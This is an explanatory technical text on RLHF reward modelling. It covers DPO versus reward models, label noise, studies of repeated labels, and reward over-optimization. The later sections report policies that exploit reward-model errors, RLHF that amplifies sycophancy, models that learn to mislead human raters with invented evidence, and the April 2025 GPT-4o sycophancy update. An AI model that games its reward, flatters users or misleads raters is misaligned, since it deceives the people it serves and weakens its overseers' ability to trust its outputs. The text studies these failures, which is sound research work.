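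Direct preference optimization (DPO) doesn't need a separate reward model or a value network, which predicts the reward for a partly written response. It also doesn't need the model to generate new text during training. The trainer computes the probabilities of responses already in the dataset, much as in supervised fine-tuning. In the original experiments, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as proximal policy optimization (PPO) on sentiment control, summarization and dialogue.

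DPO's drawback is that the policy learns only from labelled pairs. It could not have used InstructGPT's 31,000 unlabelled prompts without more labels. If training leads the policy to write a new kind of response, a reward model can score it immediately, whereas DPO needs someone to compare it with another response. A log of panel ratings has the same limitation. Sun and colleagues cite work by Azar and colleagues showing that DPO can also badly overfit pairs on which all raters agree, because its loss does not limit how far training pushes the two responses' probabilities apart.

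The implicit reward can score new responses, and *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that many projects use it to train other models. It has two weaknesses as a replacement for a reward model. Without Z(x), its scores can be compared only between responses to the same prompt. And if the trainer uses it to choose among the policy's own responses, the scores come from the same network that generated the responses, so they aren't an independent check. Sun and colleagues consider it difficult or impossible to choose among responses after training if there is no explicit reward model.

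### Recent comparisons of DPO and reward-based training

Recent results vary with the starting model. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) trained Qwen and Gemma models on HH-RLHF, a public dataset of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, and compared DPO with a baseline labelled "direct reward". The table gives each method's win rate against the original model, excluding ties.

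| Starting point | Qwen, DPO | Qwen, direct reward | Gemma, DPO | Gemma, direct reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 46.9% | 72.4% | 47.1% | 68.4% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 73.8% | 54.2% | 75.9% |

DPO did better than the other method only for Qwen after supervised fine-tuning, and most of that success came from the fine-tuning, which alone reached 79.0%. DPO changed the original Gemma model so little that 507 of 800 comparisons were ties. Each comparison was between one method and the original model, so the table can't show how often one method would beat the other.

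Sun and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ivison and colleagues in which methods with a separate reward model did better than direct methods. But such results don't isolate the effect of the algorithm. *DDO-RM* (2026) points out that DPO and reward-based methods work from different information, because only reward-based methods can use the reward model's scores. It recommends comparing reward-based methods with each other, using the same reward model, prompts and number of generated responses. To include DPO on equal terms, a trainer could use the reward model to pick winners among newly generated responses and train with DPO on the resulting pairs.

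## What many labels add, and how learned rewards compare with direct ones

Raters misread texts, get tired and change their minds, so the labels that reward models and DPO learn from are often wrong. A reward model can still be steadier than any one rater because it fits all the labels at once, and random mistakes on different responses largely cancel out.

### How random errors cancel

Suppose a reward model is trained on 400 pairs of responses, and in each pair one response answers the question and the other misses the point. One rater labels each pair and picks the better response 75% of the time, so about 100 labels are wrong. If the model treats the difference between the two responses as the same in every pair, it learns one score gap from all 400 labels. The share of correct labels will usually fall between 71% and 79%, which gives a gap of about 0.9 to 1.3. The model then ranks the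 better response first in all 400 pairs, including the roughly 100 with wrong labels.

A panel reduces random error by averaging several opinions on the same response. A reward model reduces it by combining opinions on similar responses, so it depends on how well the network identifies similar responses.

Adding more labels doesn't cancel errors that raters share. Suppose raters choose the more confident of two equally good answers 60% of the time. With 40 such pairs, the trainer could easily mistake this tendency for chance, but with 4,000, the reward model will almost certainly learn to score confident answers about 0.41 higher.

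*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* calculates how much pooling labels across pairs can help when there are K responses to a prompt and every pair has the same number of labels. One method estimates each pair's preference from that pair's labels alone. The other gives each response a single reward, which is based on its comparisons with the K − 1 other responses. The upper bound on the error is larger for the pair-by-pair method by a factor of order √K, so four times as many responses would double the advantage of pooling. The calculation assumes that one score per response can describe people's preferences, which isn't true of groups with opposing tastes. It also compares upper bounds, so the actual errors may differ by less.

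In the summarization project of Stiennon and colleagues, several people judged some of the same pairs, which allows a check with real labelers. The table shows how often a labeler agreed with another labeler, with the combined choice of several others, and with the larger of the project's two main reward models.

| Summaries compared | Another labeler | Several labelers combined | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
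| Reddit posts, small supervised model | 68.6% | 74.4% | 70.8% |
| Reddit posts, large supervised model | 70.8% | 73.1% | 69.7% |
| Reddit posts, large model after reinforcement learning | 60.4% | 66.0% | 62.3% |
| News articles, large supervised model | 66.9% | 74.5% | 66.5% |

The reward model predicted a labeler's choice about as well as another labeler did, and the combined labelers predicted it better in every row. The first row is the only one where every figure has a standard error of about two points. In the last two rows, the figures for combined labelers have standard errors of seven to eight points.

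The researchers' own choices give a similar result. On the summaries in the first row, a single labeler agreed with a researcher 77.7% of the time, the reward model 78.0% and the combined labelers 84.4%. Most of the training comparisons had only one label, so the reward model matched a trained labeler, though not a panel, without needing repeated labels.

A reward model's measured agreement with raters can't approach 100%, because the labels used for testing contain errors too. If raters choose correctly 75% of the time, a perfect reward model will match only 75% of their labels, and two raters with independent errors will agree 62.5% of the time.

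### One judgment per pair or several

A developer who can collect 6,000 judgments has to decide how many to collect for each pair. Suppose again that each rater is right 75% of the time. A majority of three is right if all three raters are right or if exactly two are, and each of these outcomes has a probability of 0.42. The majority label is therefore 84% accurate. A majority of five is 90% accurate, but using more raters per pair means labeling fewer pairs.

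We can score a label +1 if it favors the first response and −1 if it favors the second. If labels are right with probability p, their average is 2p − 1 times what it would be without errors. With p = 0.75, errors halve this average, but the labels still vary about as much from pair to pair, so it takes four times as many labels to detect a preference. In general, n labels give roughly as much information as n(2p − 1)² perfect ones.

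| Judgments per pair | Number of pairs | Accuracy of the label | Equivalent number of perfect labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,000 | 75% | 1,500 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 84% | 945 |
| 5 | 1,200 | 90% | 755 |

Single judgments are clearly better. Recording how the three raters split, instead of only the majority's choice, raises 945 to about 1,000, still well below 1,500. Under this approximation, single judgments are better even if raters are barely better than chance. Three votes then multiply 2p − 1 by 1.5 and its square by 2.25, but they require three times as many judgments.

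The calculation assumes that raters make independent errors and that all pairs are equally difficult. If raters tend to make the same mistake on a pair, extra votes correct less and single judgments look even better. Variation in difficulty also favors single judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people chose the same response again in 73.9% of repeated comparisons when they had strongly preferred it, but in only 58.6% when they had slightly preferred it. Repeated votes on close pairs would use much of the budget on choices that matter little.

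The most important assumption is that new pairs cost almost nothing. This is reasonable when a model writes the responses and the prompts come from a log of user requests. If preparing a new pair costs more than about 1.25 times as much as a judgment, taking the majority of three judgments per pair is better value than collecting one. For example, a lawyer might take 30 minutes to write a realistic prompt and 10 minutes to compare two answers to it. Preparing the pair costs as much as three judgments, so three votes per pair give about 26% more information than one for the same money.

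### Studies of repeated labels

Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, tested the choice on image classification. Their algorithm trains a network on the noisy labels and compares each worker's labels with the network's predictions. It then trains the network again, giving more weight to workers who often agreed with it. This allows the algorithm to check workers even when no two people label the same image.

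In one experiment, researchers simulated workers labeling 50,000 training images of ten kinds of object. A fifth of the workers were always right and the rest guessed, so only about 28% of the labels were correct. With a fixed budget, the algorithm made the fewest errors when each image had one label. An older method, which judges workers only by how much they agree with each other, improved as the number of labels per image rose from one to five. Repeated labels can therefore help identify careless workers if the trainer has no other way to do so.

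Khetan and colleagues also used the original labels from MS-COCO, a dataset in which real workers marked the objects in photographs. With 35,000 annotations in total, labelling as many images as possible, once each, again worked best. Their proof supports single labels when workers are right at least 82.5% of the time, which is above the 75% accuracy of the raters in the example. But in the experiments, single labels did better even at much lower accuracy.

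Results from simpler methods are less favourable to single labels. Khetan and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Ipeirotis and colleagues in which repeated labels helped when workers' accuracy was below a threshold. Lin and colleagues found that whether repeated labels helped also depended on how flexible the classifier was. In an experiment with simulated annotators in *ActiveLab* (2023), relabelling appeared vital when more than 20% of labels were wrong, even with far more unlabelled examples than the budget could cover. The raters in the worked example, who are wrong 25% of the time, would fall in this range.

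That experiment used a small dataset of robot sensor readings, and the two methods also chose new examples by different rules, so relabelling may not explain the whole difference. It still shows a weakness in the approximation, which treats wrong labels as if they only weaken the signal. A network trained on a small dataset can also memorize the wrong labels.

For preference data, one label per pair is common. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected only one, to gather as many comparisons as possible. On training pairs with enough shared labels, taking the most common choice of three labelers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. If the labelers and researchers were all equally accurate and made independent errors, 72% agreement would mean each was right about 83% of the time. A majority of three would then agree with a researcher 78% of the time, close to the observed 77%.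 At that accuracy, single labels would still provide about 1.8 times as much information per judgment as majority votes of three.

The same project found that labels given with low confidence were less useful than the others but still worth including, and that removing workers who often disagreed with the researchers didn't help. These results fit the approximation, in which any label that is right more often than not adds some information. A label that is 65% accurate is worth 0.09 of a perfect label, and one that is 85% accurate is worth 0.49.

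*ResponseRank* (2025) also treats one label per pair as normal. It uses MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 pairs with four judgments each, but randomly keeps one judgment per pair to imitate typical RLHF data. When it reduces the dataset further, it keeps or drops all of an annotator's comparisons together, because otherwise many annotators would have only one or two left, too few to learn how each person judges.

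### Test sets and other uses of repeated labels

Repeated labels are more useful in a test set, where each wrong label can make a correct prediction count as an error. If the test labels are 75% accurate, a perfect reward model scores 75%. With the majority vote of five such labels, it scores 90%. Single labels also make models look more alike. If two reward models are right 90% and 80% of the time, they score 70% and 65% on such a test. The better model still scores higher, so a large set of single labels can be enough to rank models, but it measures their accuracy poorly.

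A test set also has to be reliable for years, because developers reuse it for many models. This reuse spreads the cost of careful labeling over all the tests. Stiennon and colleagues gave each labeler a shared set of questions, about 10% to 20% of the work, to measure agreement and show people where they differed. To choose between reward models, they used only test labels whose labelers were confident enough that 80% were expected to match a researcher's choice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* likewise tests models only on strong preferences. Using only these labels makes a test more reliable but leaves out the close decisions on which a reward model is most likely to fail.

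Some items need fewer votes than others. *Minority Reports* (2025) tested a policy for skipping some of the planned labels on two image datasets with about 196,000 and 16,000 tasks. It could cut annotation costs by 35% while preserving more than 99.9% of the original majority-vote labels. *Clean or Annotate* (2021) considers another use of a fixed budget, in which the trainer collects noisy labels and then tries to correct them. One of its baselines uses 12,000 annotations to get three votes for each of 4,000 examples.

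### Accuracy, dataset size and model size

Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy on held-out data by about 1.1 percentage points, while doubling model size raised it by about 1.8 points.

Going from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons is three doublings, which adds about 3.3 points of accuracy. At the earlier rate of 67 cents per comparison, the 56,000 extra comparisons would cost about $37,000 in wages. If the trend continued, the next 3.3 points would require a total of 512,000 comparisons and another $299,000. The gain would probably require even more, because accuracy must level off as it approaches the limit set by errors in the test labels. A larger reward model requires no extra labels but takes more computing for every response it scores.

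The finished reward model also worked on texts unlike its training data. It had learned only from summaries of Reddit posts, but it agreed with labelers on 66.5% of comparisons between summaries of news articles. Labelers agreed with each other on 66.9%, though that figure has a standard error of 4.3 points.

Always choosing the longer news summary matched the labelers 62.4% of the time, nearly as often as the reward model did. The same rule matched them 54.4% of the time on the Reddit summaries in the first row of the agreement table. Part of the reward model's success on news could therefore come from giving higher scores to longer summaries, which the labelers also tended to prefer.

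Another test suggests that the reward model favoured length more than people did. Labelers made small edits to improve summaries, and then other labelers and the reward model chose between the original and edited versions. When the edit made a summary longer, people preferred the edited version 88.6% of the time and the reward model preferred it 89.2% of the time. When the edit made it shorter, people preferred the edited version 76.2% of the time and the reward model 66.0%. A reward model can agree closely with labelers on ordinary pairs and still make errors like this. A policy trained too hard on this model's scores eventually produced worse summaries.

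### Larger datasets and diminishing returns

Developers have since assembled much larger datasets, though people check only a small share of the pairs. *Skywork-Reward-V2* describes a process in which people fully verify fewer than 500,000 pairs and automatic methods curate tens of millions more. Fewer than 20 trained annotators worked for roughly nine months. Together they averaged 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week, which would come to about 80,000 to 120,000 in total. Each annotation took between 10 seconds and five minutes and cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70.

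The project also tested whether more data helped without such checks. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs to a small starting set barely improved the reward model. Adding curated pairs improved it steadily, with the largest gains in the automatic stage. Systematic errors are a more likely explanation for the first result than random errors alone, since collecting more pairs with the same fault only reinforces it. If the errors were random, 12 million independent labels should still contain much useful information, even if many were wrong. Many pairs may also have added little new information.

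These results suggest spending part of the budget on checking data instead of just collecting more. They don't show that human labels are unnecessary, because the automatic stage followed a stage of human verification. A developer who started with poor human labels might extend the errors in those labels to millions of pairs.

Outsiders don't know how many human comparisons the leading AI companies use, or how the newest models balance human and AI judgments. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no developer of an open model had published all its human preference data along with how it collected them. He names NVIDIA's HelpSteer series, including HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference, as the largest recent public source of human preferences. He also cites the research behind RewardBench 2, a 2025 test of reward models, as evidence that it helps to compare responses from the developer's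 own models, so a smaller new dataset may be more useful than a larger public one.

Accuracy figures from different tests are hard to compare. Several reward models in the HelpSteer2 experiments scored above 90 on the first RewardBench, while the reward model in the summarization project matched labelers' choices 62% to 71% of the time. Each RewardBench pair has one response known to be better, but the summarization pairs often have two plausible summaries, and people disagree about which is better. Much of the gap in scores comes from this difference between the tests, so it isn't a measure of how much reward models have improved since 2020.

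### 148,000 ratings from eBay customers

Pooling fails when ratings contain almost no information about quality. Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018), in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, studied the ratings that eBay customers gave to Spanish translations of English product titles. Customers could hover over a title to see the original and rate the translation from one to five stars. Only 34% of the titles had more than one rating, and half had five stars.

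Three bilingual experts rated 1,000 of the translations again. Their average ratings were almost uncorrelated with the customers' averages (−0.05). Customers gave one translated title, for bean seeds, one star, while the experts gave it an average of 4.66. Customers may have been rating the product, its picture or their experience with the seller. The experts didn't agree much with each other either, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.12, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their agreement was higher, at 0.45, when they only had to accept or reject a customer's rating, and a majority of the experts accepted 42.3% of the ratings.

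The researchers measured the results with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a human reference. The original translation system scored 28.38. Training it directly on the logged customer ratings gave 28.19, the same score as training on those ratings after the researchers randomly reassigned them to different translations, so the system had learned nothing useful from the customers.

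Adding a reward model didn't solve the problem. A method that combined the logged ratings with predicted rewards for new translations scored 28.41, with a standard deviation of 0.85 over two runs, and its translations needed more correction than before. The reward model's predictions were poor, with a correlation of 0.12 with customer ratings not used in training. When the same kind of network was trained on automatically calculated quality scores, the correlation was 0.88.

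In the earlier approximation, labels that are right half the time add nothing, however many there are. Likewise, 148,000 ratings unrelated to translation quality can't train a system to translate better.

Customers' searches provided a better signal. When someone searched in Spanish and clicked on a translated title, the researchers rewarded words in the title that matched the search. Training on this signal raised BLEU to 34.52. Most of the gain came from practice on product titles, since training on the same translations without the reward gave 34.39. But the reward raised the share of matching words from 63.2% to 68.1%. Customers had a reason to search and click carefully, but little reason to take care when rating translations.

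### A direct comparison on 800 translations

In their later study with student raters, Kreutzer and colleagues asked whether fewer but more careful judgments would work. They started with a system trained on 5.9 million German-English sentence pairs from general sources and tried to improve its translations of TED talks. They chose 400 sentences, each with two translations of similar length but different quality.

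A group of 16 students rated the resulting 800 translations from 1 to 5, and a group of 14 compared the two translations of each sentence. The comparisons were no more reliable than the ratings, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.24 against 0.28 for standardized ratings. Students who made comparisons found their task slightly easier. They were also more consistent with their own earlier judgments, with an average alpha of 0.51 against 0.40, but this difference wasn't statistically significant. Students who gave ratings mainly had trouble deciding how much each type of error should count, while those who made comparisons had trouble when the two translations were similar or equally bad.

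The researchers trained the translation system directly on the 800 logged translations and their averaged ratings. They also fitted a reward model to those ratings and used it to score new translations during reinforcement learning, with five samples per sentence. They trained another reward model on the comparisons, using the Bradley-Terry formula.

For each method, they also ran a simulation in which a computer calculated the judgments from reference translations. The table gives the BLEU scores.

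| Training method | Human judgments | Simulated judgments |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 27.0 | 27.0 |
| Logged rewards used directly | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Reward model fitted to comparisons | 27.8 | 27.8 |
| Reward model fitted to ratings | 28.1 | 28.2 |
| Direct reward for every new translation | – | 32.5 |

With human ratings, direct training added 0.5 points and the reward model added 1.1. The reward model's rough scores for many new translations were more useful than accurate scores for a few old ones, even though these rough scores were only weakly related to quality. Their rank correlation with an error measure based on reference translations was 0.22 in magnitude, or 0.13 for the model fitted to comparisons.

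Direct training gave a weak result because the system had too few rated translations and overfitted to them. Noise in the ratings wasn't the cause, since simulated ratings without human error gave the same BLEU score of 27.5. More reliable ratings didn't help the reward model either. Using only the eight students who agreed best with their own earlier ratings raised alpha to 0.51, but the final BLEU score was still 28.1.

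The study used an unusually large panel. If all 16 students rated all 800 translations, they gave 12,800 ratings. An average of 16 ratings has an estimated reliability of 0.86, so the 800 averages carry about as much information as 690 perfect ratings. Single ratings of 12,800 different translations, with a reliability of 0.28, would carry about as much as 3,600 perfect ratings. Either training method might have done better if the ratings had covered more translations.

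The reward model also had an advantage in the comparison because it was trained on data that direct training didn't use. To prevent overfitting, the researchers added 90,000 translations from the general data, with scores calculated from reference translations. They published no results for a reward model trained on these scores alone, so we can't tell how much of the 0.6-point difference came from generalizing the students' ratings.

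The last row of the table is the best evidence for direct rewards. When a computer scored every new translation against a reference, giving unlimited and accurate rewards, the system reached 32.5, compared with 28.2 for the simulated reward model. A human panel would not do as well, because its ratings contain errors and the computer's scoring closely resembled the measure used in the final test.

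The experiment used older translation networks, one language pair and automatic measures of quality, so its exact gains may not apply to current language models. It also didn't test a live panel, because the students rated only the original 800 translations. One pass through the TED training set, with five samples for each of its 153,000 sentences, would have produced 765,000 new translations, and a panel of 16 would have had to give more than 12 million ratings.

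## When training exploits errors in the reward model

Rough scores were enough to improve the policy in the translation experiment, but they become less reliable the more training optimizes the policy for them. Every reward model scores some responses too high and others too low. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more probable, so it favours responses that the reward model overrates. In the stage called over-optimization, the score keeps rising while people's ratings of quality fall.

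### How selection favours errors

The effect is easiest to see in best-of-n sampling, where the policy generates n responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. The policy's weights stay the same, but increasing n strengthens the selection for high scores.

Suppose the quality of responses is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each response's score equals its quality plus an independent random error with the same distribution. On average, half of the highest score is error. The highest-scoring of ten responses has an average score of 2.18 and an average quality of 1.09. With 1,000 responses, these averages rise to 4.58 and 2.29, so the score overstates quality by more, but the chosen response is still better.

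*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general rule that the share of the chosen response's lead reflecting real quality is the variance of quality divided by the combined variance of quality and error. The reliability of a panel's average is the same ratio. Normally distributed random errors therefore reduce the gain from selection, but they don't make the chosen response worse.

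Quality can fall when the errors are concentrated in unusual responses. Suppose the reward model scores ordinary responses perfectly, but one response in 1,000 contains an impressive invented statistic. The reward model gives that response a score of 5, but its quality is −2. The table shows the average result for both kinds of error.

| Responses sampled | Score, random errors | Quality, random errors | Score, rare large error | Quality, rare large error |
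|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.57 | 1.50 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.74 | 2.08 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 4.35 | −0.07 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 5.00 | −2.00 |

The invented statistic appears about 10% of the time with 100 samples and 63% of the time with 1,000. When it appears, the response containing it almost always gets the highest score. A developer who looked only at the scores would see steady improvement in both cases.

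Reinforcement learning can go further than best-of-n sampling, because each update makes the policy produce more of what scored well, and the next update starts from there. The policy can end up producing texts unlike any that the raters saw. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers even when the extra text no longer helps. In other experiments, they saw policies produce very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

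### Over-optimized summaries

Stiennon and colleagues trained policies with different KL penalties on an early version of their reward model, then had labelers compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Policies that stayed fairly close to the starting model wrote better summaries than it did. As the policies moved further away, the reward model predicted further gains, but the labelers liked the summaries less. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences.

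One policy reached a KL divergence of 250 from the starting model, or about 5.2 per token over a 48-token summary. A typical token was therefore roughly 180 times as probable under this policy as under the starting model. The reward model had learned from a fairly narrow range of summaries, and probably few of them resembled the ones this policy wrote.

Stopping training earlier gave good results. Labelers preferred summaries from the project's best policy to the human-written ones about 65% of the time, even after the researchers corrected for length.

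A fixed formula was no safer than a learned reward. When the researchers used best-of-n sampling to select summaries by ROUGE, a standard measure of word overlap with a reference summary, quality peaked sooner than with the reward models and at a much lower level. ROUGE matched labelers' preferences in about 57% of comparisons between summaries from the supervised models, but it did no better than chance on summaries from the policies trained on human feedback.

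### The curves of Gao and colleagues

Measuring such a curve accurately takes many human judgments. Gao and colleagues avoided this by using a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of people. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as the preferred one. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized policies against the smaller models and used the gold model to measure the true result.

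They expressed the amount of optimization as d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the initial one. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000. The gold score R, measured from the initial policy's average, followed these curves:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α measures the initial gain per unit of d, and β, which is unrelated to the KL coefficient, measures how quickly errors reduce that gain. Setting the slope to zero gives the peak. For best-of-n sampling, the peak is at d = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β). With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the score peaks at 1.25 when the KL divergence is 6.25, and the gain disappears when the divergence reaches 25. Halving β would double the peak score. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain disappears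 at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and its predictions held when they tested them up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right near d = 0, because its slope is infinite there.

Larger reward models delayed the decline and raised the peak. In reinforcement learning, β fell steadily as the reward model grew, while α hardly changed. Gao and colleagues interpret the fall in β as a sign that larger reward models perform better on unfamiliar responses.

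More labels also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score, but training on the same comparisons four times didn't.

The researchers tested policies of only two sizes. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from training, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same gain, so a safe KL limit for one method can't be applied to the other.

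The main weakness of the design is that the gold model is a neural network, so its judgments may be easier for another network to imitate than people's are. The experiment also treats every gold label as correct by definition, so it can't detect a policy that learns to mislead the people who supply labels.

### Later work on labels, DPO and KL limits

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the number of labels affects the curve, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. In their theory, the best achievable gain grows roughly as √(min(log M, K)), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on KL divergence. Selecting a response can do no better than picking the best of the responses the labels give information about, and the expected best of M random draws grows as √(log M).

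They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score and log M explained 99.0%, a difference too small to show which fit better. For the larger models, the square root fit better when the labels had no errors. The pattern also held approximately when random noise changed 33.6% of the labels.

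The rule implies steeply diminishing returns. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by about 1.02, and raising it by the same amount again would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. Under the rule, each doubling of the labels should raise the KL limit by only about 0.7. These numbers come from best-of-n sampling and from reweighting existing responses. Aouad and colleagues did not train a policy or use human labels, and reinforcement learning would probably need a higher limit.

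The problem can also occur without a separate reward model. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes work by Rafailov and colleagues in which DPO showed the same pattern of over-optimization, sometimes before the first pass through the comparisons was complete. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports the same pattern for RLHF, DPO and best-of-n selection. DPO's implicit reward is fitted to the same limited set of comparisons, so it can also be wrong about unfamiliar responses.

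*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) casts doubt on whether policies of different sizes share a safe KL limit. It studied a method that rewards varied output instead of penalizing distance from a reference model. With this method, Pythia models of 1 and 6.9 billion parameters drifted steadily without immediate collapse, while a 2.8-billion-parameter model was severely over-optimized at a similar KL divergence. Well-tuned training with a KL penalty stayed stable. The method differs from that of Gao and colleagues, so the two results don't directly conflict, but a developer can't safely apply one model's limit to another.

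### Defenses and what they cost

A KL penalty discourages unusual responses, including good ones. In the example with the invented statistic, a policy that maximizes the penalized reward with a KL coefficient of 2 writes the statistic in 1% of responses, and its average quality is 0.47. With a coefficient of 1, the share rises to 8%, but average quality also rises to 0.75 because the other responses improve. With a coefficient of 0.5, the share is 75% and average quality falls to −1. The best coefficient depends on the reward model's errors, which the trainer doesn't know in advance.

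In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments, the KL penalty acted like stopping training early. It did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence, though they warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Stiennon and colleagues say the penalty also keeps the policy from collapsing into a single type of response.

Early stopping requires a measure of quality other than the reward model's score. A developer could have people compare 200 pairs of responses at each of ten checkpoints. At two minutes per comparison and $20 an hour, this would cost about $1,300. Each checkpoint's win rate would have a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so a small decline could go unnoticed for some time.

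Ensembles can catch errors that only some reward models make. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that using the lowest score works as long as at least one model in the ensemble does not overrate the response. If five reward models each independently overrated 10% of bad responses, all five would overrate only one bad response in 100,000.

However, reward models in an ensemble share errors when they are trained on the same labels. *Helping or Herding?* (2023), which used human preference data, found several kinds of exploitation that ensembles did not prevent. Using the ensemble's lowest score also penalizes good responses that one model scores too low, which may make the policy too cautious.

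Running five separate reward models takes about five times as much scoring compute as running one. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes versions that need less compute, including one shared network with several output layers and a single model made by averaging the weights of several models.

Some corrections, such as subtracting an estimated length bonus, target a known weakness, so they work only for features the developer has thought of. In the summarization project, adjusting the evaluation for length reduced the rate at which raters preferred the policies' summaries by about five percentage points, so length explained part of the improvement but not most of it.

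### When people reward the wrong answer

A human panel can notice many responses that a reward model overrates. Someone who reads a summary full of disconnected phrases will give it a low rating, even if they have never seen one like it.

The panel's random errors are a smaller problem than a reward model's repeated error, because new raters will probably not overrate the same feature. Errors that people share are more serious, because training can exploit them just as it exploits errors in a reward model.

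Training can exploit reward model errors that favor sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that training increases this behavior if agreeing responses are overrepresented among those with high rewards. Suppose the starting model agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time, and raters' preferences lead the reward model to score agreement 0.5 higher than correction. The optimal policy then agrees 65% of the time with a KL coefficient of 0.25, and 97% of the time with a coefficient of 0.1.

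A small bias among raters can therefore make the policy strongly sycophantic. If the starting model almost never agrees with the false belief, the same bias has much less effect. Shapira and colleagues propose a penalty on agreement that keeps sycophancy from rising above its original level while changing the policy as little as possible. To use it, the trainer needs a reliable way to detect agreement.

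*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training could make wrong answers more convincing to people. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Raters had the passage but only three minutes to decide whether the answer was correct. In the other task, students had ten minutes to judge a computer program and could run their own tests.

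For the reading task, the researchers trained policies on two reward models, one fitted to judgments of similar arguments and one to general votes from Arena. For programming, raters typically wrote two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers imitated them by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests for the problem.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
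|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that it fell by 1.8 points with the general reward model. The raters were no less careful than before. They used the full three minutes on the reading task and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The trained models gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers, invented more convincing evidence and wrote programs that were harder to read.

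A larger panel would not have solved this, because voting corrects errors only when each rater is more likely to be right than wrong. If five people judged each answer independently at the general reward model's rates, a majority would approve 44% of wrong answers before training and 84% after.

The experiment has serious weaknesses, however. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, examined its code and found that the reward models for the reading task never received the passage. The policy received an extract too short to answer about 86% to 88% of the questions. Neither the reward models nor the policy could reliably learn which answers were correct, but the policy could still learn to sound persuasive. About a third of the programming prompts were also cut short.

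Chandna and colleagues reran the reading task with the general reward model, a newer policy model, step-by-step reasoning and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they withheld the full passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. Access to the full passages therefore made a large difference, but it was not the only reason for the improvement.

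Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two cases. The original ratings still show that people approved more wrong answers from those particular models, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens when the policy and reward model have the necessary information. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human feedback can reward a model for misleading people.

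*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern on other tests. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses received the top satisfaction rating, 48% more than before. On a marketplace test, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A flattering model also reached the public when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

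The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI also said that users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases.

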